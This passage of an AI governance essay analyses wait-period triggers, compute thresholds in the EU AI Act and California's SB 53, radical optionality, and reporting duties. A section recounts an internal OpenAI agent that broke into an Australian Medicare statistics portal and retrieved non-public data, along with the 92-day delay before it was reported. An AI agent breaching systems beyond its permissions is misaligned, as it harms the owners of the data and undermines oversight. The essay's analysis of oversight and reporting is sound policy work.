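| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
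| 60-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. The figure is small because only the pretraining run stops. Anthropic's researchers keep working, and they can apply whatever they learn in the meantime to the run that starts in January.

A waiting period does more because it applies to every generation. Suppose each new model makes research *g* times as fast as the last one did, and the company waits *w* days before using it. Research continues at the old speed during the wait, so each generation loses

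*w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days. If research speed doubles with each model, a 14-day wait costs 7 days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. If each model adds only 20%, it costs little more than 2 days per generation. The wait therefore does most when AI is accelerating fastest, which is a useful property in a brake. However, Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, while Anthropic's covers only models that advance the frontier.

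The pretraining delay gains less than 1% of a year, compared with Amodei's own "year or two". But its main purpose is to improve security and alignment before the next model exists, and six weeks may be enough to fix some known weaknesses. The delay also gives up a significant part of the company's lead, since its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks refining it anyway. Anthropic's evaluators may be able to answer that, but nobody outside the company can.

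### What one company can gain by stopping

If Anthropic had also stopped all its research while three months ahead of the next developer, it would have delayed the first dangerous system by at most about three months, because the next developer would then have built it. A stop by every American company would gain at most the lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. These limits are slightly too low, because rivals that copy the leader would also slow down, but one firm still couldn't gain a year or two by stopping. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years and therefore requires an international agreement.

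A company could still stop in the hope that others would follow. Another reader of the post suggested that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it goes fast and only 60% if somebody else does. Assuming the chance would be 95% if everyone stopped, stopping first is worthwhile only if the others are more than 57% likely to follow. The gap between 80% and 60% is questionable, because every developer can believe that it is the safest. If they all believe this, each has a respectable reason to continue, so nobody stops.

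In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies described this pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause but writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is also an if-then commitment, but it has no test or deadline, and only Anthropic would judge whether the condition had been met.

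### How reliable a trigger has to be

If progress slows, a policy like Anthropic's costs very little, because models rarely reach a new threshold. If progress continues, the policy can do real good, as the level 3 safeguards did. In a takeoff, it has to work at the thresholds that require the most expensive safeguards, with the least time for testing. Anthropic withdrew its promise for those thresholds.

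A trigger works only if somebody detects the danger, decides to act on uncertain evidence and then follows through. In the earlier invented example, holding strict controls ready was better than imposing them at once only if the chance of a missed trigger was below about 19%. If the three steps are independent and equally reliable, each has to succeed more than 93% of the time to meet that threshold. If each succeeded 90% of the time, the government would miss 27% of takeoffs.

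Anthropic's record is too short to estimate these percentages from, but it does not support figures as high as 93%. The three steps need different remedies. Faster tests would help with detection, and an outside body with the power to stop a model could decide without a stake in the company's share price. Lifland would cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which would avoid much of the dispute because inspectors can count compute more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. A rule binding every American developer would remove the excuse that domestic rivals have promised nothing, but a regulator enforcing a capability threshold would still have to rely on the same ambiguous tests.

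## Government rules with triggers and the case for building capacity first

Unlike a company's promise, a law can bind every developer that wants to do business in a territory. The European Union and California already have laws that single out the most powerful models, and both use training compute as the trigger.

### Two lines in law

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
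| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| Who can move the line | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature |
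| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, suggests that it is just as risky.

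California's revenue test spares small companies the cost of writing a safety framework, but it also lets a well-funded start-up with no customers avoid the heavier duties, even though such a company could train the world's most capable model. Under SB 53, companies that meet the test must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which few other rules address.

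Neither law prohibits training or releasing a model just because it has crossed the threshold. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but that takes a separate decision.

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The EU's postponements apply instead to the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the "digital omnibus" that the Commission proposed in November 2025 moves them to December 2027 and August 2028. It leaves the duties for systemic-risk models in place.

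SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the main threat to it is federal. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI regulation for ten years, later shortened to five, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, note that Congress had passed no substantial AI law by April. They object to federal pre-emption (overriding state law) that puts nothing in place of the state rules. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban or fill the gap soon afterwards. They would prefer a single bill that sets federal transparency rules and overrides the state versions.

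### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that efficiency improves threefold a year, which is an assumed rate. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will then take

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

after *t* years. This reaches 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, which gives *t* = log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. So by early 2029 a developer could match a model that only just crosses California's line today while using a tenth as much compute, and SB 53 would not cover it. If efficiency improved by only 1.5 times a year, the same change would take 5.7 years. At tenfold a year, which is conceivable in a takeoff, it would take one.

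Thresholds based on training cost have the same problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. According to Winter and Bullock, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure understates R1's cost because it excludes earlier experiments and later reasoning training, but R1 would probably still have been far below the threshold.

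Regulators can also infer less about a model's capabilities from its training compute than they once could. Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that recent gains have come partly from work after the main training run and from letting models reason for longer when they answer. SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning, but not compute used to answer questions. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in capability.

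The obvious remedy is to update the line, but regulators first have to decide what it is for. If they want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, they have to lower it as efficiency improves. If they want to cover only the few largest developers, they have to raise it as training runs grow. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. With fourfold growth and the assumed rate of efficiency gains, a line set at 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 would have to move like this:

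| Start of year | To keep covering the same ability | To keep covering only the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

By 2030 the higher threshold would be about 20,000 times the lower one. The lower threshold would cover many small firms and university laboratories, while the higher one would exclude models far more capable than any that existed when the legislature chose the number.

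The EU can change its compute threshold faster than California can. The Commission drafts a change, and the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. At the assumed rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. If legislators passed a bill later that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028, when the compute needed would be a third of what it was at the time of the recommendation.

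The harm from a misplaced compute threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. If it determines only who has to file reports, an error by a factor of three means that some firms do unnecessary paperwork or a few relevant ones do none. If it determined who had to stop training, the same error could halt a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is a reasonable way to choose which firms to watch because officials can count it before anyone knows what a model can do.

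### Three months without a report

An incident in Australia shows what happens when a developer has no firm duty to report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

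The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team finds and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. Nobody at the agency noticed the message until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later, and staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

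Suppose Australia had already had a policy of immediately restricting any developer whose AI agent broke into a government system. The agent would have met that condition in June, but no minister could have acted on it before September. If AI capability were doubling every month, the models would have been eight times as capable by then.

Each stage of the delay needs a different remedy. A deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident, such as the 15 days in SB 53, would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. Shortening those would require a duty to monitor agents while they work. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, and the remedy is a secure channel to officials who know what to do with a report.

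A government that wants early warning also has to ask for reports of events that did little harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so it would probably not have required OpenAI to report this breach, even to California.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response, and that it is unclear whether the agent's conduct broke any Australian law. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce mandatory safety standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. Developers would also have to report misaligned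 behaviour.

The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, covers both how agencies share information and what companies must report. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is for agencies to consider reforming the criminal law, and another suggests a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

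Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. Australia was therefore lucky to learn that it needed reporting rules from this breach rather than a more harmful one. The government still has to pass those rules and plans to legislate in 2027.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to build this kind of capacity before an emergency. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. It starts from four assumptions:

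- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

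A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Omitting it from the published list makes the argument acceptable to more people, since a pessimist can agree that governments should be better informed. But the essay still partly relies on this assumption. Winter and Bullock prefer to hold off on limits partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and someone who thinks AI will be an exception has less reason to wait.

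Most of Winter and Bullock's measures concern information. Companies would publish what they can without giving away trade secrets, and send more sensitive material, such as internal safety test results, to a federal agency. Independent auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. The Biden administration had proposed a reporting rule of this type. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies objected to details but not to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

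Reports help only if they are honest, so Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who disclose dangers. SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only when they come from staff whose job is to assess or manage that risk. An engineer elsewhere in the company might be the first to see a problem, and the problem might not break any law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, and releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a substantial and specific danger to the right agency. American railway workers already have similar protection.

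The government also needs people who can understand what it receives. Private companies can pay them many times what a ministry can, so Winter and Bullock propose faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of outside experts officials could call on in an emergency. They would also give CAISI, the federal body that tests models, a permanent legal basis and more money, since its British counterpart has about ten times the funding.

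They would let agencies write definitions such as "frontier model", because an agency can revise a rule more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute. This flexibility has limits. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold, but the AI Act itself fixes the model, rather than the company, as the target of regulation. That has left developers unsure when a modified model counts as a new one.

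Finally, Winter and Bullock want the government to write detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights, and to make compliance a condition of federal contracts. If a foreign spy has already copied a dangerous model, the developer can no longer protect anyone by delaying its release. Theft therefore removes option value in the same way as publishing the weights.

The strategy is "radical" in how much spending it calls for. Its proponents argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, the remaining 5% justifies almost any realistic cost. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of working. If success would cut the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by a tenth of a percentage point, and a takeover counts as a loss of $1,200 trillion (the figure in the earlier estimate of Plan A's costs), the programme is worth $60 billion. If success would cut the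 risk by only a hundredth of a point, the programme is worth $6 billion and the government should spend the money elsewhere. So the argument is persuasive for cheap measures such as reporting but can't justify every project that might help. Political capital is also harder to raise than money, and a legislature has limited time to pass bills.

### Which policies depend on the timeline

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position in their review for RAND by sorting policies into two groups. Some are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a technical route nobody expects, because they don't depend on a particular type of AI. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of trends and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only under certain assumptions about timelines. Imposing aggressive safety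 requirements now is justified only if dangerous AI is near, while waiting to see how jobs change fits only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and to specify the dates or events at which they will reconsider them.

Nearly everything in radical optionality belongs in the first group. That is a strength, but it also means a government could carry out the whole programme without choosing any of the strict controls it might need in a takeoff.

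Sarma and colleagues also advise timing action differently for each policy area. Security measures should respond to what a model has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company can use it. This requires access to models before release, so governments should prepare for the shorter plausible timelines. Policies on jobs can respond to measured changes in employment, wages and productivity. But governments have to build retraining schemes and benefit systems years in advance, since a sudden wave of job losses would leave no time to set them up.

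They would continue support for AI research, infrastructure and talent at any pace of progress, because stopping and starting is expensive. This advice is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that American leadership in AI is worth having on every timeline, which is what supporters of a race and supporters of a slowdown disagree about. If a takeoff is close and alignment is hard, public money that speeds up AI research could make the problem worse.

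### If the capacity comes too late

Suppose it takes three years to staff a strong technical agency and equip it with secure laboratories. An agency started today would be ready at the end of 2029, more than a decade before Ege Erdil's median date for full automation but at least two years after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

Winter and Bullock discuss this only in passing. They accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent, but argue that even a hurried government project would go better with informed officials. Sarma and colleagues say more bluntly that many of these preparations will not be ready in time if some heads of AI companies are right about when such AI will arrive. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize whatever they can finish quickly.

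That advice changes the order of Winter and Bullock's list, because some of the measures take much less time than others. A company can send its existing test results to an agency within weeks of a legal order. Whistleblower protection takes effect on the day it becomes law. Hiring takes longer, and securing a laboratory against a determined foreign state may take years. If the US government had kept the proposed reporting rule, its officials would probably have more than a year of reports by now, without having hired many people to collect them.

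### Abuse of the new powers

Giving the government more capacity to regulate could also lead it to regulate badly or use its powers against opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that legislatures should supervise the agencies, and that most of their measures give officials little power they could abuse. Getting better at safety testing, for example, does not make a state much more dangerous to its citizens.

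Because of this danger, they leave out one obvious measure, expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They think the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed a government using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might also need to quickly force a company to change a model or cut it off from defence contracts. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would make it harder for a government to replace reluctant staff with obedient AI.

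This restraint is reasonable, but under radical optionality, officials might know that a model was dangerous and still have no law designed to stop it. In the invented example of strict controls held ready, the government could impose them as soon as the trigger was met. Without such a law, officials would turn to whatever powers they had, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export licensing to force two Anthropic models offline. A narrow power to order a short pause, subject to court review, could be safer for both the public and the companies than a broad power that Congress wrote for another purpose.

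### Whether it mainly suits industry

Many AI companies already support several of these measures, including testing and audits. This suggests that the measures impose only a small burden, but also that they would prevent little of what companies want to do. A critic could fairly suspect that "prepare now, regulate later" is a convenient way to delay limits.

In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) replies that people who want strict rules should still prefer this approach to the status quo. Bullock and Winter add that the stricter proposals, such as a treaty against frontier development, have no realistic chance in the near future. They also argue that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, because a voluntary group can't force a member to follow its standards.

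The first reply assumes that a light law doesn't make a strict one less likely. Suppose a light law is worth 10 units and a strict one 100. The light law is then worth passing if it lowers the chance of the strict one by less than 10 percentage points. The drop could be larger if legislators treated the subject as settled, or if the bill also overrode stricter state laws. A light law could instead raise the chance of a strict one, because reports might reveal a danger that persuades people. The risk of a drop is smaller if the light law requires legislators to review it by a set date and leaves states free to act on anything it doesn't cover.

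### When the evidence comes and nobody acts

Winter and Bullock expect that if serious risks to the public become apparent, a strong response may be "politically inevitable". Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations and one supposedly difficult benchmark after another, but that no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. In Australia, however, the government announced a new regulator less than two months after the prime minister's office heard of a fairly minor breach. This is only one case, but it suggests that politicians respond more readily to an incident involving their own citizens than to a test score.

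An agency also has to be free to give unwelcome advice. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that, under a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it hard to build an expert staff there. More capacity in such an agency may achieve little if the president doesn't want to hear that a model is dangerous.

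An automatic trigger would reduce the need for political will. Xavier recommends such triggers for public institutions that use AI. If a named capability or pattern of incidents appears, stricter access controls, independent review or even suspension should follow without a new decision.

Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires" because the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, experts dispute what it means when a model reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would have officials reconsider their plans when a model reaches a threshold, without committing them to a particular response.

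How much an automatic rule would help depends on where the process is most likely to fail. Suppose detection and follow-through each work 95% of the time. If officials also decide to act 95% of the time, the government misses about 14% of real dangers, and an automatic rule reduces that only to 10%. If officials decide to act just 60% of the time, the government misses 46%, and the automatic rule reduces that to 10% too. By the earlier regret calculation, the policy can miss up to about 19% of dangers and still be useful, so in the second case it would be useful only with the automatic rule.

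The objections of Sarma and colleagues are strongest against responses that could do great damage if the threshold turned out to be wrong, such as an automatic halt to all training. They are much weaker against temporary measures that would do little harm if triggered by mistake. A law could require that when a model reaches a named threshold, the developer must give government testers access within days and delay any public release for 30 days. If only the developer's own staff use the model, the law could require weekly reports on whether it is helping to train a successor. These requirements would take effect without a minister's approval. Before the 30 days ran out, officials would have to extend the delay or publish their reasons for letting it end.
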